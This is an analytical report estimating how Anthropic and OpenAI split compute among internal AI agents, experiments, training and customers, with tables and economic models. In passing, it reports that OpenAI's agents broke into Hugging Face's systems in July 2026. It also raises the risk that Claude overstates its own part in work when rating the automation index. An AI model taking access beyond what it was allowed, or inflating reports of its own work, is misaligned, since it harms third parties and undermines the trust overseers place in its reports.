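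Anthropic has better data, and a few outsiders have seen some of it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's data included Anthropic's spending on inference for agents over time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. But Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

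### Anthropic's agents and its automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their R&D is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also gave Anthropic's own figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, not counting agents on other platforms.

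Anthropic also introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At AL0, a task involves no AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no human involvement. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

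Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude tends to overstate its own part in a project, the index is too high.

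The 26% is a share of work, not of compute. For example, Claude might lead a hundred bug fixes that together use a few chips for an afternoon, while a person decides to start a training run on 20,000 chips. The bug fixes would raise the index much more than the training run would lower it, although the training run uses nearly all the compute.

Anthropic's figures on safety research say more about compute. In the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute used for "AI-driven" R&D. These two percentages put a ceiling on the AI-driven part. If that part is a fraction *a* of all R&D compute, AI-driven safety work takes 12% × *a* of the total. It can't exceed all safety work, which takes 6%:

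12% × *a* ≤ 6%, so *a* ≤ 50%

AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, or 57% allowing for the largest possible rounding error. Anthropic's definition of "AI-driven" is unclear. It may include the experiments that agents launch, in which case the agents' own inference used less than this maximum. It may also exclude agents that work under close human direction, in which case their inference would be additional.

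### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

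By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates OpenAI charges outside developers. The 90th-percentile user was using more than $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

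Average use must be well above the median. If a tenth of the staff used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% used at least $600, the average was at least

(10% × $7,000) + (40% × $600) = $940

per person per day, even if the other half used nothing. The heaviest users could raise it much further. A lognormal distribution, which often fits data with a few very large values, would put the average near $3,800.

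OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organization, but at the averages of $940 to $3,800 per person per day, every day of the year, each 1,000 people would use $0.34–1.4 billion of inference a year at API prices. With the 52% gross margin that OpenAI forecast for 2026, serving it would cost about $0.16–0.67 billion, or 0.5–2% of the $32 billion OpenAI planned to spend on training models that year. For an organization of 3,000, the cost would equal 1.5–6% of that planned spending.

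### An estimate for Anthropic in August 2026

Anthropic's agent count allows a more direct estimate:

cost = agents × tokens per second × seconds × serving cost per token

No lab publishes the second or fourth of these inputs for its own agents, so the results below are estimates based partly on assumed numbers, not figures Anthropic has disclosed.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
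| Agents at work | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | Anthropic's count, doubled in the high case to allow for other platforms |
| Output tokens per second, per agent | 10 | 30 | 100 | Assumed, using Anthropic's count of agent decisions |
| Serving cost per million output tokens | $3 | $15 | $37.50 | List prices and gross margin, plus an assumed allowance for reading |
| Cost in August | $2.4 million | $36 million | $603 million | Arithmetic |
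| Share of R&D compute | 0.1% | 1.8% | 30% | Arithmetic, with R&D compute at $2.0 billion a month |

The token rates are based on Mint's report that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents working around the clock made those decisions, each agent made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. The three rates correspond to totals of 800, 2,400 and 8,000 tokens per decision, including reasoning, code and messages. Those totals are guesses, and the billion decisions may include some made by agents outside the main platform.

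Anthropic's list price per million output tokens is $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. At the first half's 85% gross margin, those tokens would cost the company about $3 and $7.50. Both models went on sale in September, so they are stand-ins for whatever the agents were running in August. Agents also read a lot, including files, error logs and the record of their own earlier steps. The low case uses the Opus cost and adds nothing for reading. The middle case doubles the Fable cost to allow for it, and the high case multiplies the Fable cost by five.

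The table's comparison with R&D compute is based on the assumption that R&D took 60% of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. R&D took at least 66% in the first half, but the assumed share is slightly lower because some of the expensive short-term capacity probably served customers. If R&D took only 40%, every share in the table would be 1.5 times as large.

The low and high cases each require all the uncertain inputs to err in the same direction. The cost of an agent-hour is a better check because it combines the token rate and the cost per token. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, as retold on the blog Gaugr, Claude agents worked for a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. OpenAI's figures give an average of at least $940 for 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or at least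 $38 an hour.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents worked about 22.3 million hours in August. If the two hourly prices, about $22 and $38, are retail and serving costs are 15% of retail, the agents cost $75 million or $127 million to run, about 4% or 6% of R&D compute. Using the lognormal average for OpenAI raises the price to about $150 an hour and the share to 25%, so the high case is not absurd.

The *AI 2027* compute forecast provides a check that doesn't depend on prices. It projects 600,000 AI researchers in late 2027 running on about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 each. At that rate, Anthropic's agents would need 45,000 H100-equivalents. At $1.95 an hour each, that would cost $65 million a month, about 3% of R&D compute. The middle case and three of the four checks fall between 2% and 6%, somewhat below the 5–10% that the forecast's summary gives for the end of 2027.

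Internal Claude use also seems to have taken a modest share of Anthropic's R&D compute in April, when the retail value of that use passed the company's monthly payroll. R&D expenses other than compute, including stock compensation, averaged at most $0.64 billion a month in the first half of the year. If payroll was no larger than that, serving the internal use cost less than $100 million a month, or less than 10% of R&D compute spending at the time. Sales and operations staff accounted for some of that use.

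The estimate leaves out the compute used to supervise the agents. An online monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, and a second system reviews transcripts afterwards. If the monitors are large models, they could add noticeably to the total.

### Why the share could rise quickly

The number of agents at work depends on how many tasks people give them and how long each task lasts:

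agents at work = tasks started per hour × hours per task

If Anthropic starts 10,000 tasks an hour and each takes three hours, 30,000 agents are working at any moment. If the tasks grow to 12 hours and researchers delegate at the same rate, that number rises to 120,000. In the middle case, this would raise the agents' share of R&D compute from 1.8% to about 7%, if total R&D compute stayed the same.

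Agents' tasks seem to be getting longer. In Anthropic's study of its programming tool, Claude Code, the longest-running sessions went from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were also learning to leave the agents alone for longer. The study covers general use of Claude Code, not specifically Anthropic's own research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that if current trends hold, AI systems could handle tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. An agent might finish such a task much faster than a person, but it would still run longer than most agents do now.

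OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents (agents started by other agents). A researcher with a hard problem might have eight agents attempt it and keep the best answer. This uses eight times the compute of a single attempt, but it is worthwhile if it saves a few days of a highly paid researcher's time.

Agents' share of R&D compute could change quickly. At OpenAI, agent running time more than tripled relative to human work between the end of May and mid-August. If an agent-hour keeps using the same amount of compute, agent use triples every quarter, and R&D compute grows fourfold a year, or 1.4-fold a quarter, a share of 1.8% would reach about 18% after three quarters. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because growth like that often slows once everyone has adopted a tool.

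Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI does most of the development and people set the direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company thinks 100 people could then do the work of an organization of 100,000. AI running on inference compute would do nearly all the work in such a lab.

### What could keep it small

Agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and the experiments usually cost more than the agents do. In the middle case, an hour of agent work costs

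30 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds × $15 per million tokens ≈ $1.62

Suppose an agent spends one hour writing the code for an experiment and analyzing the result. The experiment trains a small model on eight H100s for six hours, which costs $96 at $2 per chip-hour. The agent's work accounts for less than 2% of the total cost. Even with the high case's token rate and cost per token, that hour of work costs $13.50, or 12% of the total. If every agent needs experiments like this one, a lab can't make AI labor a large part of its R&D compute, because each additional agent requires experiments that cost much more than the agent does. AI labor's share would rise if agents spent more time thinking before each experiment, or worked on problems that need no training run, such as making software faster.

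OpenAI has some evidence of this pressure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. METR, however, found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

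Human attention is also scarce. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who has to correct an agent every hour or two can't manage a hundred of them. METR heard at Anthropic that most of the speedup comes from AI assisting people rather than agents working alone, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

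Cheaper inference also tends to lower the agents' share of compute. If the cost of a task falls by 40%, as Anthropic claims its customers' costs did with Opus 5.5, agents have to do two-thirds more work to keep their share constant.

### Agents that launch experiments

These estimates include only the agents' own inference. A training run that an agent starts still counts as an experiment, but compute is harder to classify when the experiment itself consists of running a model. An agent testing whether a new instruction improves Claude's coding might have 500 copies of Claude each write a program, give half of them the instruction and compare the results. The copies are being tested, so their inference counts as experiment compute. If the agent also uses the best of the 500 programs in its own project, some of that inference is also labor.

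In Anthropic's safety experiment from April, AI agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. According to Gaugr, the agents recovered 97% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The $18,000 in compute may cover both the agents' reasoning and the models they tested. If half of it paid for the tests, agent labor cost about $11 an hour instead of $22.50, and the corresponding estimate for Anthropic falls from 4% of R&D compute to 2%.

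Monitoring is another unclear case. OpenAI's agents increasingly watch training runs, and this work may take many hours but few tokens. An agent that checks a run every ten minutes for two days adds six eight-hour days to OpenAI's count of agent work, but the training itself uses nearly all the compute.

According to *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, OpenAI's early plans were for the research intern to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Even 200,000 H100s would have been about 11% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so the figure may include the chips for the intern's experiments as well as those for running the intern itself.

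A lab could therefore publish very different figures for the same month, depending on what it counts. The inference that agents use to think and write was probably a few percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in August. The share could have been several times larger if it included all the compute used by work the agents started, up to the ceiling of about half implied by the safety figures for July.

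## How labs set the split and how much compute can be moved

A lab that wanted more AI workers or experiments could move chips from serving customers. In theory, it should keep moving them until one more chip is worth the same in either use. Each move gains less than the last, because the lab tests its best waiting ideas and drops its least profitable customers first.

The rule is hard to apply because a lab learns within weeks what a customer pays, but may not know what an experiment was worth until a model comes out a year later. In practice, managers argue over the split, and contracts and hardware limit how far they can change it.

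### The cheapest mix of training and serving

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* addresses a narrower problem, which is how to give users a model of a given quality with the least compute. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or roughly 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training adds a backward pass, which takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to a year of OpenAI's output.

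Epoch AI found a reason to expect this. A lab can often reach the same quality by spending more compute on either training or inference. It can train a small model on far more text than usual, so that each later answer takes less compute, or it can train less and have the model attempt each problem several times. A 2023 survey of such techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson suggests that each can cut one kind of compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI rounds this to an even exchange.

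With an even exchange, a lab that multiplies its training compute by some factor can divide its inference compute by the same factor and keep the same quality, so the product of the two stays constant. A lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, or 101 in total, could instead use 10 for each, or 20 in total. For a given quality, the total is smallest when the two amounts are equal.

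The exchange may be uneven. Suppose that raising training compute by a factor of 10^β lets the lab cut inference by a factor of 10^α. For small changes, β% more training then saves about α% of inference. At the cheapest mix, the added cost equals the saving, so β × training = α × inference, which gives

training's share = α / (α + β)

If α is 2 and β is 1, training should get two-thirds of the compute. A lab with 300 zettaFLOP would then use 200 for training and 100 for inference. A lab that started with 150 for each could reach the same quality with a total of about 283 by shifting some compute toward training. Making the same proportional shift from the 200–100 split would raise the total needed for the same quality to about 315.

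The table applies this formula to the techniques in the survey. The last column is approximate because the calculation uses the whole range over which each exchange works, while only the exchange rate near a lab's current choice matters.

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
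| Searching ahead through possible moves, as in game-playing models | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained model) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | about 50% |
| Repeated attempts, when checking answers is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, when checking answers is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |

One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α were about ten times β or a tenth of it, and nothing in the survey is close to either ratio. Epoch AI thinks the argument is most likely to fail if labs exhaust the known techniques. A lab that had used every available method to reduce inference compute might still spend most of its compute on inference. The argument also depends on labs knowing in advance how much customers will use a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both underestimated demand.

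In practice, labs have spent less on final training runs than on inference. OpenAI spent roughly $0.5 billion on final runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so final runs made up about 22% of the combined total. If Anthropic's final runs took 10–23% of its R&D compute, as at the other labs with estimates, the equivalent share for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 was about 17–32%. These shares are lower than most in the table, but they still put inference spending at no more than about five times spending on final runs.

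This calculation leaves out experiments and internal AI labor, because it takes the methods for building a model as given and counts only the compute used to train and serve it. Labs use experiments and AI workers to find better methods, which benefit later models. OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and customers in 2025 doesn't confirm Epoch AI's rule, because final training runs were only a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute.

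The trade-off suggests that a lab could prepare to divert compute from inference by using more for training first. A lab that minimizes total compute with an even split, 10 zettaFLOP each for training and inference, could halve its inference compute without lowering quality if it doubled its training compute. It would use more compute in total but need fewer chips to serve customers later. Training the replacement model takes months, so a lab that needed the compute sooner would have to give customers a weaker model or serve fewer of them.

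### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Key Context in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get. He said the company's "most intense internal conversations" are about how to divide the limited supply.

In a Bloomberg podcast in September 2026, Brockman called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He compared it to allocating capital and said he does as little of it as possible. "Mark" and "Jakob", presumably research chief Mark Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, decide how to divide compute within research, which is separate from the larger split between research and customers.

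Brockman probably has a lot of influence over that larger split. CzechCrunch's *V OpenAI roste moc jednoho muže, ale Altman to není* reports that he now runs both OpenAI's products and its computing infrastructure, which together have almost 1,500 employees. He therefore both wants chips for ChatGPT and is responsible for supplying them. This could make it easier to move chips between uses, or it could favor products over research.

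Anthropic describes its chips as a single resource shared by all workloads, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. To carry out those decisions, Anthropic built a coordination layer that spreads work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The system sends each model to whichever chip is most efficient at the time, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Without software like this, a lab would have to adapt a workload by hand for each type of chip before moving it.

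Anthropic warns investors that if it doesn't allocate compute effectively, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately, Financial Express reports. It also admits that it has underestimated its needs before, which disrupted its plans to develop and release products, according to IT Masters Mag. A lab that can't forecast its needs a year ahead has to buy expensive short-term capacity later or take chips from another use.

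### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company publicly promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" over four years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that allocation. It got far less, through a regular compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said there had never been clear metrics.

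The promise was also smaller than it sounds. "Secured to date" seems to mean the compute that OpenAI had or had ordered in mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it would own later. OpenAI's data centers used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, by the company's figures as given by Epoch AI. If the 2023 capacity was all that OpenAI meant, the pledge came to

20% × 0.2 GW = 0.04 GW

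or about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. Contracts for chips not yet delivered would raise the figure. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years instead of providing it throughout, the annual amount would be lower.

A team could hardly have enforced a promise that could be read in so many ways, especially when managers reopened the budget every three months. A promise to keep a fixed share of compute for customers during a takeoff, or to limit the share for automated research, would have the same problem. Any such promise would have to specify the unit, the total to which the percentage applies and the period before anyone could check it.

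### Compute that has already moved

The clearest example of a lab moving compute is Anthropic's daily shift of chips between customer inference and training. By October 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on 1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Most of them served customers, but *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that a portion did training runs in the evening. Anthropic paused those runs during the day, when customers needed the chips. Lennart Heim had wondered whether labs use quiet hours for research, and Anthropic does. It can also move chips in either direction within hours.

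The size of the portion isn't public, but an example suggests what it could be worth. Suppose that a fifth of the chips trained models for ten hours a night. With each Trainium2 counting as about 0.66 of an H100, that gives

1 million × 0.66 × 20% × 10 hours ≈ 1.3 million H100-hours a night

This is the same as about 55,000 H100s running around the clock. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilization needs 46.8 million H100-hours, so it would take about 36 nights, not counting time lost to stopping and restarting.

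Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, so this kind of sharing could cover much of the company's compute. But if a lab's researchers already use the quiet hours, the lab can't count those hours as extra compute in a takeoff.

At OpenAI, growing demand has instead shifted compute toward serving customers. In a video described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research. Anthropic likewise used the data center it rented from SpaceX in May 2026 to raise customers' usage limits.

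OpenAI also abandoned video generation to concentrate on its text models and on a "superapp" for chat, coding and browsing, Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Asked about the change, Brockman said that OpenAI lacked the compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

The coverage is less clear about what happened to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of a Brockman interview, reports that OpenAI did not shut Sora down but moved its compute to another line of models. Kantrowitz's account deserves more weight because he interviewed Brockman and published the exchange. In both accounts, OpenAI prioritized other models over video because compute was short.

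Even so, Sora isn't a clear example of a lab moving compute from customers to R&D. A video product needs compute for both training and serving, and so do the models that benefited. OpenAI may have moved research chips to other research and serving chips to other products.

Safety problems can also change the split. Exame reports that OpenAI slowed several runs and reworked many of its processes after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Brockman called the adjustment very painful. Slowing a run frees chips for other uses, even though the run is as valuable as before. If a takeoff brought more such incidents, a lab might be unable to use diverted chips for the research it most wanted to speed up.

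### What the lab can't easily take back

A lab may be unable to divert the chips that cloud companies use to sell its models. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft used to sell Claude made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

The estimate starts from a report that Anthropic paid the cloud companies $360 million that year and that they receive about half of the gross margin on these sales. With a margin of 40–80%, they would keep 20–40% of the revenue from the sales, which implies sales of $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. At the lowest margin, however, the sales would be 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Since inference took about 40% of compute, the compute behind these sales would then be about 16% of the total.

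The share has probably grown since then, because cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If they also accounted for 48% of the compute that served paying customers, marketplace customers used up to $1.14 billion of compute, or 13% of the total. The table shows how much compute Anthropic could still divert if it could reclaim none of that marketplace compute. The customer amounts are all upper limits, and R&D compute was at least $5.93 billion.

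| What Anthropic moves to R&D | Compute, first half of 2026 | Share of total | Increase in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customer inference | $3.02 billion | 34% | 51% |
| All except sales through cloud marketplaces | $1.88 billion | 21% | 32% |
| Half of that | $0.94 billion | 10% | 16% |
| Free users only | $0.64 billion | 7% | 11% |

Cloud sales would therefore reduce the maximum gain by more than a third. OpenAI's estimates already exclude the chips Microsoft uses for its cloud sales, so they need no such deduction.

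Supplier contracts restrict a lab's spending more than how it uses its compute. Anthropic can't leave most of its large supply agreements unless the supplier fails to deliver. Tom's Hardware reports that it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. These terms don't stop Anthropic from using the chips for research, but doing so wouldn't lower its bill.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many of them did, Anthropic would still have to pay for the idle chips, and research would be the obvious use for them. A lab could therefore move compute to research because demand fell, without having chosen research over sales.

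A lab may not have the right to cut off a customer, even one who is free to leave. Businesses that have built a model into their own products may have paid for guaranteed capacity, and a lab that withdrew it could owe damages. Anthropic's top five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. If they also used a quarter of the compute that serves paying customers, dropping all five would free at most about 7% of the lab's total compute, no more than ending free access might.

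### Daily peaks

The number of chips a lab can move from serving customers to research without turning anyone away changes over the day. Suppose 100 chips serve customers, who need all of them for 16 hours a day and half of them for the other eight. Customers use 2,000 chip-hours a day, and another 400 go unused. If the lab permanently moves 20 chips to research, customers lose 320 chip-hours in the busy period and none at night, so moving 20% of the serving chips cuts service by only 16%.

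In this example, research gains 480 chip-hours, 160 of which had been idle. If the lab was already training models on the idle chips at night, as Anthropic does, the net gain is only 320 chip-hours, the same amount that customers lose.

Night-time work also has to tolerate interruptions. A training run can save its progress and stop in the morning, but the chips then have to load the models that serve customers, and the run has to resume in the evening. This schedule suits a small experiment better than a run that the lab's next release depends on.

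### Chips and networks

The largest training runs need many chips joined by fast connections. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, a first for the company, Brockman said in an interview summarized by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*. In such a run, groups of chips work on different batches of text, then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. A full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 trillion bytes. A slow connection or a failed chip can hold up the whole run.

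Serving places far less demand on the network between data centers than training does. Each copy of the model runs on its own group of chips and doesn't need to exchange data with the other copies. A request and its answer usually amount to a few thousand bytes of text. A lab can therefore serve customers from many scattered sites, but it can't simply combine those sites into a cluster to train the next Astra.

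The chips used for training and serving may also differ. When a model writes an answer, the chips spend much of their time fetching its parameters from memory, so a chip with fast memory may be a good choice for serving even if it does arithmetic at an ordinary speed. Training does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Brockman told Key Context that OpenAI uses AMD and Cerebras chips alongside Nvidia's, depending on the workload. A chip chosen for one job may still do another, but less efficiently, so 10,000 chips diverted from other work may add less to a training run than 10,000 chips bought for it.

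### Research that suits serving chips

Much of a lab's research doesn't need a giant cluster. The comparison below is based on how each kind of work uses the chips, not on measurements at a lab.

| Research work | What it needs | Fit with serving chips |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | Tens of thousands of chips exchanging data at every step | Poor |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Many separate copies of a model, with regular updates | Good |
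| Synthetic data | Many separate copies of a model | Very good |
| AI agents | Separate copies, plus ordinary computers to run their code | Very good |
| Small training experiments | A few chips to a few hundred, close together | Good if the sites have suitable networks |

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks, often called rollouts, can run far from the cluster that updates the model. Each serving site needs the current version of the model and a set of tasks, and it sends back the finished attempts and their scores. If a site has to switch its chips back to serving customers, the lab loses a few unfinished attempts. The main difficulty is keeping the sites up to date, because attempts from a version several updates old are less useful for training the current one.

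More attempts require more updating. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 80,000 chips for attempts and 20,000 for updates. If the lab doubles the attempts by moving 80,000 chips from customer inference, it also needs about 20,000 more for updates, unless it discards the less informative attempts.

The lab could instead move the original 80,000 chips' worth of attempts to the serving sites and use the freed chips for pre-training or large experiments, if those chips have the right network. In this way, chips diverted from serving can support a large training run without taking part in it. In Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 20% of its compute in 2026 for synthetic data, 4% for AI researchers and 28% for customers. The first two uses are mostly inference, so the chips serving customers could take over nearly all of that work and release up to 24% of the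 fleet for other research. The gain would be smaller if the company already did this work on chips unsuited to training.

AI agents are the easiest research use to expand on customers' chips, because an agent working for the lab puts much the same load on them as an agent working for a customer, and the lab may already have the model loaded. Agents can also wait when customers are busy, since a six-hour research task can often take eight hours instead. In the first half of 2026, a tenth of Anthropic's customer inference would have equaled about 5% of its R&D compute. If its agents used 2–6% of R&D compute, the rough estimate for August, adding that tenth would let it run about two to three and a half times as many agents.

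## How much research the diverted compute would buy

Even a lab that could overcome all these limits and move every customer-serving chip would gain a modest amount of R&D compute. In the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for R&D and internal work and at most $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Moving all the paid serving would have multiplied its R&D compute by

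(5.93 + 2.38) / 5.93 = 8.31 / 5.93 ≈ 1.40

Moving the free users' compute as well would have raised the multiplier to about 1.5. The table compares this with other periods and with OpenAI, using Epoch AI's reconstruction for 2024 and estimates from press reports for 2025.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | R&D multiplier, paid serving moved | R&D multiplier, all serving moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | unknown | 1.36 |
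| OpenAI, 2025 | $8.3 billion | 1.54 | about 2 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.20 billion | 1.85 | 1.94 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.93 billion | 1.40 | 1.51 |

The multiplier shrinks as the customers' share of compute falls. At Anthropic, that share fell between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which cut the possible gain roughly in half. If the share fell to 20%, diverting all of it would add only 25%. A lab that learns to serve customers with fewer chips therefore has less compute to divert, and gives up more revenue for each chip it diverts.

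With 1.5 times the R&D compute, a lab could finish six months of experiments in four months if it could run enough of them at the same time.

### Giving all the chips to one use

The multiplier is much larger if all the diverted chips go to one small use. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its compute for internal AI labor, 10% for final training runs and 46% for experiments. R&D then totals 66%, as at Anthropic, and paid serving takes 27%.

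| Use that receives the 27 points | Share before | Share after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI labor | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| Final training runs | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| Experiments | 46% | 73% | 1.6 |
| All R&D, in any proportion | 66% | 93% | 1.4 |

If internal AI labor started at 5% of total compute, the diverted chips would multiply it by 6.4. For Anthropic in August 2026, the rough estimate is 2–6% of R&D compute, or about 1.3–4% of total compute. Starting from that share, the diverted chips would let the lab run 8 to 21 times as many agents.

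These large multipliers may not last, because labs are already giving agents more compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share can't exceed 100% now, so it was at most 1% at the start. Adding 27 percentage points to a 1% share multiplies a lab's AI labor by 28, but adding them to a 20% share multiplies it by only 2.35.

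A larger final training run would produce a better model instead of more copies of the current one. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Multiplying a training run by 3.7 would then add

6.5 × ln(3.7) ≈ 8.5 points

That is about half of the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from the much later Claude Opus 4.8. The slope may overstate what compute adds on its own, because it comes from comparing different models, and those trained with more compute have often had better algorithms too. The run would also take months to produce a result, and chips used for serving are poorly suited to it.

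### When more AI workers run short of experiments

With 3.7 times as many AI workers and no additional experiments, a lab wouldn't get 3.7 times as much research. How much it would get depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between AI labor and experiments. Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula for this:

research input = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

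*L* is AI labor and *E* is experiments, both measured relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The weight *a* sets how much a small increase in labor matters compared with a small increase in experiments. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and 3.7 times the labor, ρ is −1 and research input becomes

1 / (0.5 / 3.7 + 0.5) ≈ 1.57

The formula is undefined at σ = 1 and σ = 0, but it has a simple limit at each. At σ = 1, research input is *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*), which here is the square root of 3.7. At σ = 0, it is the smaller of *L* and *E*, so adding workers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

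| Elasticity | 3.7 times the labor | 6.4 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 1.73 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.84 | 2.32 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.53 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.14 | 3.11 | no limit |

Tom Davidson of Forethought uses a formula of this kind in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He finds that at ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The gain from unlimited labor depends heavily on the elasticity, and ranges in the last column from none to unlimited. The elasticity matters less for a lab that diverts chips from its customers. As it rises from 0.5 to 2, the gain from 3.7 times the labor rises only from 1.57 to 2.14.

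### What the example leaves out

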